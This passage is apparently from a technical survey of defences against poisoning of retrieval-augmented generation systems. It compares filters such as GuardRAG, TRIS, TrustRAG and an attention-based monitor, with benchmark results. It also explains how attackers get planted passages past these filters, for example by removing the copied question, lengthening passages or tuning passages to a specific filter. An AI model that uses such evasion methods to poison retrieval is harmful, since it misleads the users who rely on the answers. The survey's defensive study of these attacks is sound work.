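An attacker who plants five passages for the same question usually repeats one false claim in all of them, so the passages end up close together in embedding space. To detect this pattern, TrustRAG groups the retrieved passages with K-means, which assigns each item to the nearest of a fixed number of centres, and removes those that are suspiciously alike. It then asks the model to answer from its own knowledge and the remaining passages. RAGDefender also filters retrieved passages by grouping them.

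GuardRAG, the filter by Jiao and colleagues, chooses its grouping distance separately for each question:

1. It retrieves ten passages where an ordinary system would retrieve five, and drops near-copies (those with a cosine similarity of at least 0.98).
2. It measures the distance from each passage to its nearest neighbour and sorts these distances. The midpoint of the widest gap becomes the threshold.
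3. It merges the closest passages and groups step by step, and stops when the average distance between any two groups exceeds the threshold. If the threshold is above 0.702, a cap based on the spacing of clean passages, it forms no groups.
4. It gives each group of three or more passages a suspicion score, r · ln(n + 1) / σ, and removes the group with the highest. Here n is the number of passages, r is the similarity of the group's centre to the question, and σ is the passages' average distance from that centre.

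Suppose that five of the ten passages for the question about OpenAI's chief executive are planted and name Tim Cook. Three news articles name Sam Altman in similar terms, and two other pages discuss the company in general. The nearest-neighbour distances are 0.30, 0.30, 0.32, 0.34 and 0.36 for the planted passages, 0.50 for each news article, and 0.80 and 0.85 for the general pages. The widest gap is between 0.50 and 0.80, so the threshold is 0.65. If the average distance between the planted passages and the news articles is greater than 0.65, they form two groups, and the general pages remain ungrouped.

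| Group | Passages (n) | Similarity to question (r) | Distance from centre (σ) | Suspicion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted passages | 5 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 7.3 |
| News articles | 3 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 3.8 |

GuardRAG removes the planted passages, and the model reads five clean ones. But the score measures agreement, and honest sources also agree with each other. Without the planted passages, the news articles would be the only group of three or more, and GuardRAG would remove them instead.

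Jiao and colleagues added reworded versions of correct passages to a clean corpus. GuardRAG then removed 35.6% of the clean passages, compared with 11.4% in ordinary clean retrieval, and accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. Exact copies did not reduce accuracy, because GuardRAG's first step drops them.

Against PoisonedRAG, with five of the ten passages poisoned, the filter cut attack success on GPT-4o from 30% to 8% on HotpotQA, from 40% to zero on Natural Questions and from 23% to 2% on MS MARCO, and accuracy rose to 84–88%. Part of the gain in accuracy comes from retrieving ten passages rather than five. With Llama-2-13B and three poisoned passages, grouping among only five retrieved passages cut attack success from 76% to 8% but left accuracy at 60%. Starting from ten raised accuracy to 86%, since more good passages remained after filtering.

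An attacker who used GuardRAG's output to choose more widely spaced passages succeeded on 23% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 6% for the ordinary attack. An attacker who plants only one or two passages may avoid the filter altogether.

### Three checks in one filter

*TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) combines three checks on a pool of 50 retrieved passages. The first computes new embeddings with a model other than the retriever, sorts the passages into three clusters and keeps the largest. The second removes any passage whose opening words have an overlap above 0.8 with the question. This works because the standard form of PoisonedRAG puts the question at the start of each poisoned passage so that the retriever finds the passage.

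The third layer prompts a language model to answer the question from memory, summarise each passage's claims and judge whether they conflict with that answer. It removes a passage only if the contradiction is strong and there is no sign of a genuine update, and keeps the passage if the judgement is uncertain. By default, TRIS uses this slow layer only when the other two layers disagree.

Under PoisonedRAG with GPT-3.5-turbo, the results were:

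| Question set | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, TRIS | Accuracy under attack, undefended | Accuracy under attack, TRIS | Accuracy with no attack or defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 67% | 3% | 33% | 74% | 76% |
| HotpotQA | 87% | 14% | 13% | 58% | 74% |
| MS MARCO | 64% | 4% | 32% | 76% | 82% |

The second layer accounts for nearly all of the improvement on Natural Questions. On its own, it cut attack success to 4%, compared with 33% for the first layer alone and 68% for the third. When the attacker reworded the question at the start of each passage, the second layer removed almost nothing and attack success rose to 32%. Always running the third layer lowered that to 15% but added 16–19 seconds per question.

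The third layer seems to depend on what the model already knows, so Bin Munir and colleagues tested it on ten questions about events after the model's training. It made no judgement on any of them and removed none of the 50 clean passages, while the first two layers removed all 30 poisoned ones. The third layer therefore does nothing, and no harm, when the model lacks the relevant knowledge. This result does not extend to wrong or outdated knowledge, which the test did not cover.

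TRIS also needs a large pool of retrieved passages. With only five, the usual number in this literature, clustering was unreliable and attacks succeeded on 85–93% of questions.

In the same tests, TrustRAG with its second stage switched off held attack success to 2% on Natural Questions, 11% on HotpotQA and 20% on MS MARCO. However, Bin Munir and colleagues describe TrustRAG as a learned trust score, while Zhang and colleagues describe it as using K-means clustering, so the two groups may have tested different versions.

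### Answering again without each passage

RAGuard's second defence, the Zero-Knowledge Inference Patch (ZKIP), judges a passage by its effect on the answer. The model first answers from all five passages, then answers five more times with a different passage left out each time. The suspicion score of passage i is

Aᵢ = (1 − sᵢ) + 0.5 · max(0, ΔHᵢ)

where sᵢ is the similarity between the full answer and the answer without passage i, and ΔHᵢ is how much the model's uncertainty falls when that passage is gone. ZKIP removes the passage with the highest score before the final answer.

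If one of the five passages names Tim Cook and the model gives that answer, removing the passage changes the answer to "Sam Altman". The two answers might have a similarity of 0.4, which gives the passage a score of at least 0.6. The other passages score about zero, because removing any one of them leaves the answer as "Tim Cook". If two passages name Tim Cook, though, removing either one doesn't change the answer, so both also score about zero.

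A correct passage can also get a high score if it is the only one with the answer. The uncertainty term is meant to distinguish such passages from poisoned ones, on the theory that removing a poisoned passage makes the model more certain and removing a good one makes it less certain. Kumar and colleagues have not yet measured how much each term contributes.

On Natural Questions with 10% poisoning, ZKIP cut attack success from 10.1% to zero. This was an easy test because the attack was weak even without the defence, each question had at most one poisoned passage among its five, and Kumar and colleagues did not try the PoisonedRAG attack. The retriever found the correct passage for only about a quarter of questions, with or without ZKIP. ZKIP needs six model calls to examine five passages.

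Two poisoned passages that agree could get past both GuardRAG and ZKIP, because GuardRAG looks for three or more passages that agree and ZKIP works only when the poisoned passage is on its own.

### A shared benchmark

GuardRAG's tests used ten passages per question, TRIS's used 50, and ZKIP's used five with at most one poisoned, so their results can't be compared directly. RAG Security Bench (RSB), which Zhang and colleagues published in May 2025, holds these conditions constant. It predates TRIS, GuardRAG and ZKIP and does not include them, but it tests seven earlier defences against 13 attacks: seven that push a chosen false answer, three that cause refusals, and three that cause refusals only when a question contains a trigger phrase.

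RSB uses five standard question sets and two enlarged versions of each. For every set and type of attack, it targets 100 questions for which the system does not already give the attacker's answer. By default, Contriever retrieves five passages and GPT-4o-mini writes the answer. GPT-4o-mini also judges whether each answer is correct or matches the attacker's, which avoids some of the problems of string matching. The figures are averages over five runs.

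The table gives attack success and then accuracy on Natural Questions for three attacks: PoisonedRAG, a hidden instruction to give the false answer, and passages that a language model wrote to make the system refuse.

| Defence | PoisonedRAG | Hidden instruction | Refusal attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% / 27% | 94% / 2% | 87% / 13% |
| Rewording the question | 62% / 25% | 93% / 1% | 97% / 2% |
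| Embedding length | 61% / 27% | 94% / 3% | 87% / 12% |
| Perplexity | 60% / 27% | 94% / 3% | 88% / 12% |
| AstuteRAG | 58% / 39% | 42% / 42% | 1% / 73% |
| InstructRAG | 57% / 39% | 41% / 54% | 0% / 78% |
| RobustRAG | 31% / 43% | 28% / 39% | 11% / 78% |
| TrustRAG | 5% / 68% | 3% / 72% | 1% / 74% |

Without an attack, the undefended system answered 82% of the questions in the first two columns correctly and 99% of those in the third.

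At the threshold used against PoisonedRAG, the perplexity filter blocked no passages, poisoned or clean, so the drop from 62% to 60% must be noise. Zhang and colleagues attribute this failure to the variety of the corpus, which makes it hard to find one threshold that suits every kind of source. The embedding-length filter failed in the same way.

Like InstructRAG, AstuteRAG relies on prompting. It asks the model to write down what it knows and merge this with the passages. Both methods worked better against refusal attacks than against false facts, and both more than halved the success rate of the hidden instruction. Refusal attacks and hidden instructions try to control the model's behaviour, which a prompt to reason about sources can counter. Such a prompt helps less against false statements of fact, which don't try to control behaviour.

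RobustRAG halved PoisonedRAG's success rate, although RobustRAG's proof of robustness does not apply here because most of the passages were poisoned. RobustRAG also causes some refusals itself. Under Phantom, a trigger attack whose passages never reached the context, it refused 14% of the questions, while the undefended system refused none.

The retriever's similarity measure mattered more than most of the defences. The Phantom attack failed completely when the retriever used cosine similarity, which compares only the angle between embeddings. When Zhang and colleagues switched to the dot product, which also takes the embeddings' length into account, the attack succeeded on 97% of questions.

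The 62% attack success rate depends on which model writes the poisoned passages. GPT-4o-mini wrote them for the main tests. When GPT-4.1 wrote them instead, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 84% of questions against the same undefended system. RSB did not repeat its defence tests with these stronger passages.

### Why TrustRAG scored so well

TrustRAG performed clearly best on Natural Questions, but most of its accuracy probably comes from what the model learned in training. About 96% of the passages retrieved in the PoisonedRAG test were poisoned, so a filter that removed all of them would usually leave the model with nothing to read. TrustRAG removed nearly all of them, and its second stage then prompted the model to use its own knowledge. The questions cover well-known facts from Wikipedia, and GPT-4o-mini can answer many of them without documents.

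The accuracy figures fit this explanation. TrustRAG scored 68–72% under all seven attacks that push a false answer. The enlarged versions of Natural Questions contain many more correct passages, which should have raised TrustRAG's accuracy if it was using them. It still scored only 67–73%, while the accuracy of the undefended, unattacked system rose from 82% to 98%.

Under PoisonedRAG on the original corpus, TrustRAG's false-positive rate, the share of clean passages it blocked, was only 3%, but there were hardly any clean passages to block. When no poisoned passage reached the context, TrustRAG blocked 26% of the clean ones. In the two enlarged corpora under PoisonedRAG, it blocked 94% and 99% of them. Zhang and colleagues found in its logs that it often removed every retrieved passage, even when all were harmless.

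The two highest rates overstate the problem because Zhang and colleagues generated the extra passages with GPT-4o-mini and began each one with the target question, making them much more alike than independent web pages would be. TRIS's second layer would probably remove these passages too. The 26% rate is a better estimate for an ordinary corpus, but it is still high for a system that is usually not under attack.

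The cost also varies with the questions. Under PoisonedRAG, TrustRAG kept attack success between 6% and 9% on the other four standard sets:

| Question set | TrustRAG accuracy under attack | Undefended accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 79% | 100% |
| MS MARCO | 77% | 92% |
| HotpotQA | 60% | 92% |
| SQuAD | 49% | 93% |

A company's private files would be a harder case than any of these, because the model did not learn their contents in training and would have only the retrieved documents to rely on.

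### Adding correct documents

The enlarged corpora were a test of the attacks, but they also suggest a defence. Zhang and colleagues added either five or 30 correct passages for each target question. On Natural Questions, with no filter at all, the fall in PoisonedRAG's success described earlier came with a large rise in accuracy:

| Correct passages added per question | Attack success | Accuracy under attack |
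|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 27% |
| 5 | 11% | 65% |
| 30 | 3% | 89% |

In the original corpus, the retriever finds only one correct passage for most questions, so five poisoned passages outnumber it. In the corpus with 30 added passages, attack success was 3% with or without TrustRAG, but the filter lowered accuracy by 16 points, to 73%.

Some attacks remained more effective, including CorruptRAG, which makes each poisoned passage persuasive enough to work alone. The success rate of its stronger version fell from 88% to 50% and then 20% on Natural Questions, but on MS MARCO it was still 44% after the larger addition.

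Nobody can use this exact method in practice, since it requires knowing every question and its answer in advance. The added passages were also unusually easy to retrieve because each began with the question. Still, the result suggests that poisoning is most likely to work on facts with few sources, such as a fact about a small company or a recent event that may appear on only one page. A well-known fact that appears on dozens of pages is hard to displace. The owner of a corpus can reduce the risk by including several independent sources on the subjects that matter most.

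### Retrieving only when needed

A system that doesn't retrieve documents for a question can't read poisoned ones. RSB includes three designs that decide whether to retrieve, and their results differ widely.

FLARE has the model answer from memory first and retrieves documents only if the model gave its answer a low probability. PoisonedRAG succeeded on 11% of Natural Questions with FLARE, compared with 62% for the ordinary system, and accuracy under attack was 65% instead of 27%. Adaptive-RAG uses a separate classifier to decide whether a question needs retrieval. It gave almost no protection, as PoisonedRAG succeeded 55% of the time and the hidden instruction 94%. RQ-RAG, which also breaks questions into parts, did slightly worse than the ordinary system against PoisonedRAG, which succeeded 70% of the time.

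FLARE's protection therefore depends on how often this model answers these questions from memory, and it has the same drawback as TrustRAG. In the corpus with 30 added passages per question, FLARE's accuracy under PoisonedRAG was 77%, while the ordinary system reached 89% by using the documents. FLARE will also give an outdated answer, without searching for a newer one, whenever the model is confident of a fact that has since changed.

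## Re-tests of the filters with benchmark flaws removed

Many of the filters' best results come from tests in which every poisoned passage began with the target question. The second layer of TRIS is designed to detect this pattern. Other filters can come to depend on it without their designers noticing, because legitimate pages rarely contain a user's exact question. These filters may let through the same false claim when the question is missing.

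Kumar and Sahaym checked what kind of poisoned passages 21 published evaluations had used. They then ran eight filters, including their own, on passages with and without the giveaway to measure its effect.

### What the published evaluations used

| Poisoned passages | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| Contained the target question verbatim | 8 |
| Had an unusual length or repeated text instead | 5 |
| Had neither | 2 |
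| Not clear from the published material | 6 |

The first group includes the evaluations of TrustRAG, RAGDefender and TRIS, as well as the shared benchmark RSB. In the second group, the tests of RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG used false text repeated up to ten times. (RobustRAG's certificate does not depend on these tests.)

Twelve of the 21 papers gave no false-positive rate at the threshold in use, and only one gave a ranking measure such as AUROC. Three described a test without the question but reported only attack success, so a reader cannot tell how many clean documents the filters blocked.

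Some of the confusion comes from how Zou and colleagues published their passages. Their archive stores only the generated text, and their code adds the question when it plants a passage. Two research groups can therefore both report a test against PoisonedRAG even though only one of them included the question in the passages.

### Two measures of a poisoned test set

Kumar and Sahaym propose two measures that anyone can compute from the poisoned passages and the clean corpus before running a filter. Containment is the share of poisoned passages that include their target question verbatim, ignoring capitals, punctuation and spacing. Length overlap is the share whose word count lies between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the clean documents' word counts. A test set whose poisoned passages could not be identified by either a copied question or their length would have a containment near 0% and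 a length overlap near 100%.

Their four corpora had these values under PoisonedRAG:

| Corpus | Documents | Containment | Length overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 24,295 | 100% | 100% |
| Medical abstracts | 21,000 | 100% | 0% |
| Financial reports | 24,991 | 100% | 91% |
| Legal contracts | 33,530 | 100% | 0% |

The legal figure partly reflects how Kumar and Sahaym prepared the corpus. They cut the contracts into pieces of exactly 150 words, so a passage of any other length stands out.

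Two detectors, each using a single fact about a document, were built to measure how much a filter can gain from giveaways in the benchmarks. The first checks whether the document contains the question. On Natural Questions, it caught every poisoned passage and blocked only 2.5% of clean ones. The second counts the document's words. On the medical corpus, it caught every poisoned passage and blocked no clean ones. Neither detector examines what a document claims, so a filter that scores almost perfectly on these test sets may also be detecting only such giveaways.

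### Removing the question

The most informative test used the passages that Zou and colleagues wrote for Natural Questions. Kumar and Sahaym deleted the question from the start of each passage and changed nothing else. The retriever still returned 93% of the passages for their target questions, compared with 99% before.

RAGuard's performance fell the most among the filters that had worked at all. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes this filter, which is different from the retriever-training method of the same name. It blocks a passage if perplexity varies unusually between the passage's parts or if the passage's similarity to the user's question is unusual. A question at the start of the passage could affect both measures. Without that opening question, RAGuard's AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758 and its miss rate rose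 from 19.1% to 76.3%.

| Filter | Missed, with question | Missed, without | Clean blocked, with question | Clean blocked, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question check alone | 0% | 88.2% | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| RAGuard | 19.1% | 76.3% | 6.5% | 6.1% |
| Duplicate check | 67.8% | 98.9% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 100% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| DRS (unusual embeddings) | 85.4% | 93.0% | 15.4% | 16.4% |
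| Contradiction graph | 93.5% | 86.6% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| RAGDefender | 4.5% | 17.2% | 2.5% | 11.7% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0% | 7.0% | 14.9% | 15.3% |
| Kumar and Sahaym's filter | 1.5% | 11.8% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

The contradiction graph comes from ReliabilityRAG, a method that needs a majority of the candidate passages to be benign. Five of the ten candidates were planted, which helps explain the graph's poor result.

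Kumar and Sahaym's own filter appears to have passed the test, with an AUROC of 0.990, but they attribute this to the second giveaway, passage length. The planted passages had a median of 28 words, compared with 81 for clean documents, and word count alone gave an AUROC of 0.864. A length overlap of 100% had not ruled out this giveaway, because clean documents on Natural Questions vary so widely in length that even very short passages fall inside the normal range.

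### A failed threshold and a lost signal

Kumar and Sahaym's filter relied on different giveaways in the two corpora. Removing the question from the poisoned passages raised the filter's miss rate by 42 percentage points on the financial corpus and by one point on the medical corpus. Lengthening the poisoned passages to match clean documents raised it by one point on the financial corpus and by 98 points on the medical corpus. A researcher who ran only one of these controls on a single corpus could conclude that the filter was sound.

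Adding sentences from clean documents to a passage makes it longer, but also more like an honest one. Kumar and Sahaym therefore repeated the test with the words of those sentences shuffled, which keeps the length and vocabulary but removes the meaning. The perplexity filter missed 36% of medical passages lengthened with real sentences and RAGuard missed 52%, but neither missed any lengthened with shuffled words. The real sentences, not the length, had caused the failures, and Kumar and Sahaym withdrew a claim about perplexity from an earlier draft.

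Two filters failed under both versions. With shuffled words, the share of medical passages missed rose from 0% to 82.7% for the first stage of TrustRAG and from 0% to 98.6% for Kumar and Sahaym's filter. The second filter still had an AUROC of 0.953, which is the example used earlier to warn that AUROC can be misleading.

A small example shows how a filter can fail like this. Suppose it blocks documents that score 0.5 or more, and five clean documents score 0.05, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. The scores of five poisoned documents might change in either of two ways when a giveaway disappears:

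| Situation | Poisoned scores | AUROC | Missed at 0.5 | Best available repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giveaway present | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95 | 1.00 | 0 of 5 | None needed |
| Threshold fails | 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.035 | 0.92 | 5 of 5 | A threshold of 0.1 misses one and blocks no clean documents |
| Signal lost | 0.06, 0.045, 0.025, 0.015, 0.012 | 0.52 | 5 of 5 | Catching four means blocking four clean documents |

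When only the threshold fails, the poisoned documents still score higher than most clean ones, and a lower threshold recovers much of the protection. If the scores of poisoned and clean documents overlap completely, no threshold can separate them.

The threshold was the main problem on the lengthened medical passages. The filter had learned to treat short documents as poisoned, so extra length counted as evidence that a document was safe. When Kumar and Sahaym removed length from the filter's inputs, its miss rate on the shuffled-word passages fell from 98.8% to 2.6%. Resetting the threshold from the scores of clean documents helped less. On passages lengthened with real sentences, it cut the miss rate from 98.3% to 75.0% and raised the false-positive rate by about 1.5 points. A different type of model trained on the same inputs missed none of the lengthened passages, so filters that learn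 from examples do not inevitably fail in this way.

Removing both giveaways from the medical passages lowered the AUROC to 0.503, which is about chance, and resetting the threshold changed the miss rate by only three percentage points. Those passages were poor attacks, however, because the retriever returned only 18% of them. On Natural Questions, a version of the attack that imitated genuine passages lowered the AUROC to 0.518. The retriever still returned 86% of these passages, and the filter missed 94.8%.

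RAGuard, too, failed without the question mostly because its scores then did little to distinguish poisoned passages from clean documents. Even with its threshold reset to block 5% of clean documents, it would have missed 79.6% of the poisoned passages.

Operators would struggle to notice either failure. They can set a threshold using their own clean documents and confirm that it blocks few of them, but this does not show how many poisoned documents get through.

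### Filters that look for redundancy

Deleting the question leaves another regularity of PoisonedRAG's passages in place, the repeated false claim that TrustRAG and RAGDefender look for.

Kumar and Sahaym also tested the two filters with the designers' released code, so as not to rely on their own versions. They gave it ten passages per question, five clean and five poisoned. TrustRAG's first stage removed 99.6% of the poisoned passages when they included the question and 98.0% when they did not. RAGDefender removed 88.4% and 83.0%, respectively. Redundancy among passages is therefore a more durable signal than the presence of the question, at least against an attacker who plants several similar passages.

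TrustRAG normally filters only the five passages its retriever ranks highest, and the same result looks less useful in that setting. With the question in place, all five passages were poisoned for 86 of 100 questions, and TrustRAG returned an empty context for 84. The model could then answer only from memory, as it probably did in RSB's tests.

When the question was deleted from the poisoned passages, an average of 2.4 of the five retrieved passages were poisoned, down from 4.8. TrustRAG then removed 85% of the poisoned passages it received, compared with 99% before. Including the question therefore helps the attacker get passages into the context but also helps some filters catch them, and an evaluation that deletes it has to account for both effects.

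Clean documents can also repeat one another. In Kumar and Sahaym's version, TrustRAG's first stage missed 0.9% of poisoned passages on the financial corpus but blocked 66.5% of clean ones, so its low miss rate there is weak evidence that it can tell the two apart.

### Small corpora, and a test at full size

The re-test has substantial limits. It used one retriever, 40 questions for each combination of corpus, attack and filter, and corpora of 21,000 to 34,000 documents, whereas other studies use millions. Kumar and Sahaym re-implemented most of the filters, and their versions may differ from the originals in ways that matter. They found one such error in an earlier draft, where their version of DRS blocked most clean documents because they had calibrated it on too few examples.

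In 15 of the 16 combinations of corpus and attack, they also generated the poisoned passages from published templates, which can make the passages unusually easy to detect. The perplexity filter missed only 6.2% of the templated medical passages but all the passages Zou and colleagues wrote for Natural Questions. The experiment that deleted the question from the original passages is therefore stronger evidence.

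Containment and length overlap predicted which corpora would produce near-perfect scores, but this was tested on only four corpora. The predicted direction was wrong for 40 of 90 individual combinations of corpus, attack and filter.

A separate study, *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026), removes the doubt about corpus size by testing a three-stage defence on the full Natural Questions corpus of 2,681,468 passages. The first stage screens each document, the second ranks retrieved documents by trust, and in the third, three language models from different companies vote on the answer. The study used the original PoisonedRAG passages, five per question.

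| Question set | Passages | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, TriShieldRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | With question | 79% | 1% |
| Natural Questions | Without question | 56% | 62% |
| HotpotQA | With question | 89% | 10% |
| HotpotQA | Without question | 86% | 85% |

Every passage received a suspicion score of exactly 0.5, the blocking threshold, when the question was present. All 500 passages got through the first stage without the question, and the same happened on each of the three corpora tested.

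The other two stages could not make up for this because they relied on agreement. The planted passages resembled each other more than the clean ones did, so the second stage often trusted them more. When the three models disagreed, the third stage discarded the least trusted document and tried again, and that document was often clean. Mohanty and colleagues traced this by fixing the number of poisoned passages among the five that the models read:

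| Poisoned passages of five | Attack success | Agreement among the models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 |

The three models agreed most when they were almost always wrong. They came from different companies, but their answers were not very independent because all three read the same passages. RobustRAG avoids this problem by having the model read each passage separately.

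The defence also discarded a clean document on 11 of 100 questions when there was no attack. The released first stage had an inactive outlier detector, which Mohanty and colleagues never fitted to the corpus. They leave open whether it would have caught some of the passages.

### Attackers who know the defence

Leaving out the question is about the smallest change an informed attacker could make, and few designers have tested their filters against much more. In their own tests of RAGuard, Cheng and colleagues had a language model or human annotators reword the poisoned text.

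The TRIS test with a reworded question, described earlier, went a little further, with an attacker who knew which layers the defence had but not their settings. After rewording, almost all of the attacker's passages were still retrieved, with an average of 4.97 out of five reaching the pool of 50. On Natural Questions, the first two layers still gave some protection, lowering attack success from 45% to 32%. Always running the third layer halved attack success and raised accuracy from 43% to 61%. Bin Munir and colleagues also compared TRIS with TrustRAG's fuller version on 30 questions, found no clear difference and withdrew their claim of an advantage. They did not test attackers who also know the clustering model or the thresholds.

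Attackers who tune their documents to a particular filter get more of them past it. One such attacker got 97.7% of its documents past Kumar and Sahaym's filter. Without further tuning, 89.7% of the same documents also got past RAGuard and 36.8% got past RAGDefender. TrustRAG's first stage missed 6.9% of them, but it also blocked 48.7% of clean passages. An attacker who targeted one of these other three filters could probably get more documents past it.

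In *ShieldRAG*, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) try to reduce dependence on the first retrieval. Their defence produces a candidate answer from each retrieved passage, searches again for evidence about each candidate, and excludes the passages that produced the candidates. It also blocks passages that share unusually many or few words with the question. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the second search draws on the same corpus, so it can find more poisoned passages as well as more evidence.

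A reranker, a second model that improves search by reading the question together with each candidate passage and reordering the candidates, can also give some protection. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, trained one on 1,000 clean examples and used it to choose five passages from 100. They added the question to every candidate, clean or poisoned, so that its presence no longer gave planted passages an advantage. With Llama3-8B on Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 72.6% to 34.8%. Accuracy without an attack rose from 33.4% to 37.4%, whereas most of the filters did not improve it.

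The protection was much weaker against poisoned passages written with rerankers in mind. These succeeded on 63.0% of questions when the attacker had no access to the reranker and on 72.2% when the attacker did. Adding another defence helped only in part:

| Defence alongside the reranker | PoisonedRAG | Attacker without access to the reranker | Attacker with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 63.0% | 72.2% |
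| RobustRAG | 28.8% | 62.4% | 69.2% |
| TrustRAG | 21.8% | 36.0% | 48.0% |

RobustRAG's certificate offers no protection here, because the five planted passages can fill all five places in the context. Even a single passage planted by the attacker with access succeeded on 58.6% of questions when the reranker was the only defence. A redundancy filter would not catch that attack, because it looks for groups of passages.

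### What an evaluation should report

Kumar and Sahaym turn their results into six rules for anyone who publishes a test of a filter:

1. Give the containment and length overlap of the poisoned passages, along with the spread of lengths in the clean corpus. Measure the passages as the attack plants them, because stored copies may lack the question.
2. Run at least two controls and report those that make no difference. Any control that adds text needs a comparison with meaningless text of the same length.
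3. Report the miss rate and the false-positive rate at the threshold the filter will use, as well as AUROC. If the filter outputs probabilities, check their accuracy at the share of poisoned documents expected in service.
4. State how many distinct scores the filter produced. In 12 of 26 tests, three different ways of setting the threshold led to identical decisions on every document, so those tests could not show that one way was better.
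5. Compare filters at the same false-positive rate, or at a stated cost for each kind of error. A filter that misses nothing but blocks more than half of clean documents is refusing documents in bulk, not detecting poison.
6. When a passage evades a filter, show that the retriever still returns it and that its false claim is intact. The medical passages without either giveaway evaded the filter completely, but fewer than a fifth of them would have reached it.

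## Monitors that read the model's attention and activations

An attacker can forge a document by copying a news article about OpenAI and changing only "Sam Altman" to "Tim Cook". The length, style and vocabulary stay the same, so a filter that reads the text has almost nothing to detect. *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) tested its text-based checker on an assistant that answers questions about secure programming. The checker caught every poisoned case that contained a hidden instruction, but none that contained a contradiction or a subtle change. It caught 58% of the cases with a swapped name, but 71% of its alarms in that test were false.

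A monitor measures a document's effect on the model instead of examining its wording. Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026), in *Through the Stealth Lens*, argue that when most of the retrieved passages are genuine, an attack can succeed only if the planted passages have unusually strong influence on the model. If nine passages name Altman and one names Cook, the model will answer "Tim Cook" only if that one passage influences it far more than the others. This imbalance should be detectable inside the model even if the passage reads naturally. The argument fails once planted passages are in the majority, because none of them needs unusual influence.

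### Attention to each passage

When a language model writes a word, each attention head gives every earlier word a weight, and the weights from one head add up to one. The AV Filter, which Choudhary and colleagues first released in June 2025, uses these weights as a rough measure of influence:

1. The model answers from all the passages. A[i, j] is the weight that the i-th word of the answer gives to the j-th word of the context, averaged over all layers and heads.
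2. For each passage z, the filter finds the α words that receive the most attention and adds up their weights: Score(z) = Σᵢ Σⱼ A[i, j], where i runs over the answer and j over those α words.
3. It divides each score by the total for all passages. The result, as a percentage, is the normalised passage attention score.
4. It calculates the variance of these percentages. If the variance is above a threshold δ, the filter removes the passage with the highest score and repeats the process with the rest.

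The filter stops when the variance is low enough or when it has removed as many passages as the operator expects to be bad. Long passages can receive more total attention because they have more words, so counting only the five or ten words with the most attention removes that advantage. Setting α = ∞ counts every word.

Suppose a system retrieves five passages, the model answers "Tim Cook", and the filter may remove up to two passages. The numbers in this example are invented. In passage 3, the most attended words receive a total weight of 0.18 from "Tim" and 0.22 from "Cook", so the passage's score is 0.40.

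| Passage | Names | Score | Share, first round | Share, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Altman | 0.12 | 15% | 28% |
| 2 | Altman | 0.10 | 12.5% | 26% |
| 3 (planted) | Cook | 0.40 | 50% | Removed |
| 4 | Altman | 0.10 | 12.5% | 25% |
| 5 | Altman | 0.08 | 10% | 21% |

The average share in the first round is 20%, so the variance is (25 + 56.25 + 900 + 56.25 + 100) / 5 = 227.5. This is above the threshold of 26.2 that Choudhary and colleagues use, so the filter removes passage 3. The model then answers "Sam Altman" from the other four passages. The variance is now 6.5, below the threshold, so the filter stops.

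The threshold of 26.2 is the average variance plus one standard deviation when Llama 2 runs on clean RealtimeQA passages, with ten passages per question. If one passage receives s per cent of the attention and the other nine share the rest equally, the variance is (s − 10)² / 9, which passes 26.2 when s reaches about 25. A clean passage could easily take a quarter of the attention if it were the only one that answered the question.

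### What the AV Filter stops, and what it costs

The main tests used 100 questions per set and one poisoned passage in ten. With Mistral-7B and Llama 2, the filter removed the right passage in 86% of the attacks that had succeeded without it. These are the results on RealtimeQA's open-ended questions with α = ∞, before and after adding the filter:

| Model | PoisonedRAG success | Hidden-instruction success | Clean accuracy |
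|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 23% → 9% | 27% → 2% | 72% → 64% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 17% → 7% | 88% → 5% | 61% → 56% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29% → 6% | 14% → 3% | 71% → 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B version) | 17% → 9% | 50% → 10% | 56% → 57% |
| GPT-4o | 27% → 9% | 33% → 7% | 70% → 63% |

The choice of α matters more than it appears from this table. With Llama 2 and passages from Wikipedia, hidden instructions succeeded on 86% of Natural Questions without a defence. With α set to count every word, attack success fell to 46% and clean accuracy stayed at 46%. Counting only ten words per passage cut attack success to 6%, but also reduced clean accuracy to 36%. An operator would have to choose between these settings without knowing which attack to expect.

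The AV Filter often raises false alarms. At the threshold used in the main tests, it removed a passage from clean retrievals on 9–11% of multiple-choice questions, 24–26% of open-ended RealtimeQA questions and 36% of Natural Questions. Choudhary and colleagues tried four thresholds, with false-positive rates from 0.05 to 0.45. These rates are per question, whereas most false-positive rates for filters are per passage. The filter could remove at most one passage in ten, so a rate of 36% means that it blocked about 3.6% of clean passages. Removing a clean passage does little harm if several others agree with it, but leaves the model without a source for the answer if no other passage contains it.

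The poisoned passages may also have been easier to catch than they should have been. Kumar and Sahaym point out that the PoisonedRAG passages contained the false text twice, and at 370–390 characters they were about twice as long as the clean ones. When the filter counts every word, that extra length raises their scores. With Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions, it removed the right PoisonedRAG passage in 77% of successful attacks when it counted every word, but in only 47% when it counted five. Length cannot be the whole explanation, because the hidden-instruction passages were no longer than clean ones, give or take a few characters, and the filter caught 81–100% of them. (Those passages did contain the user's question word for word.)

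### D-SCAN and the word count

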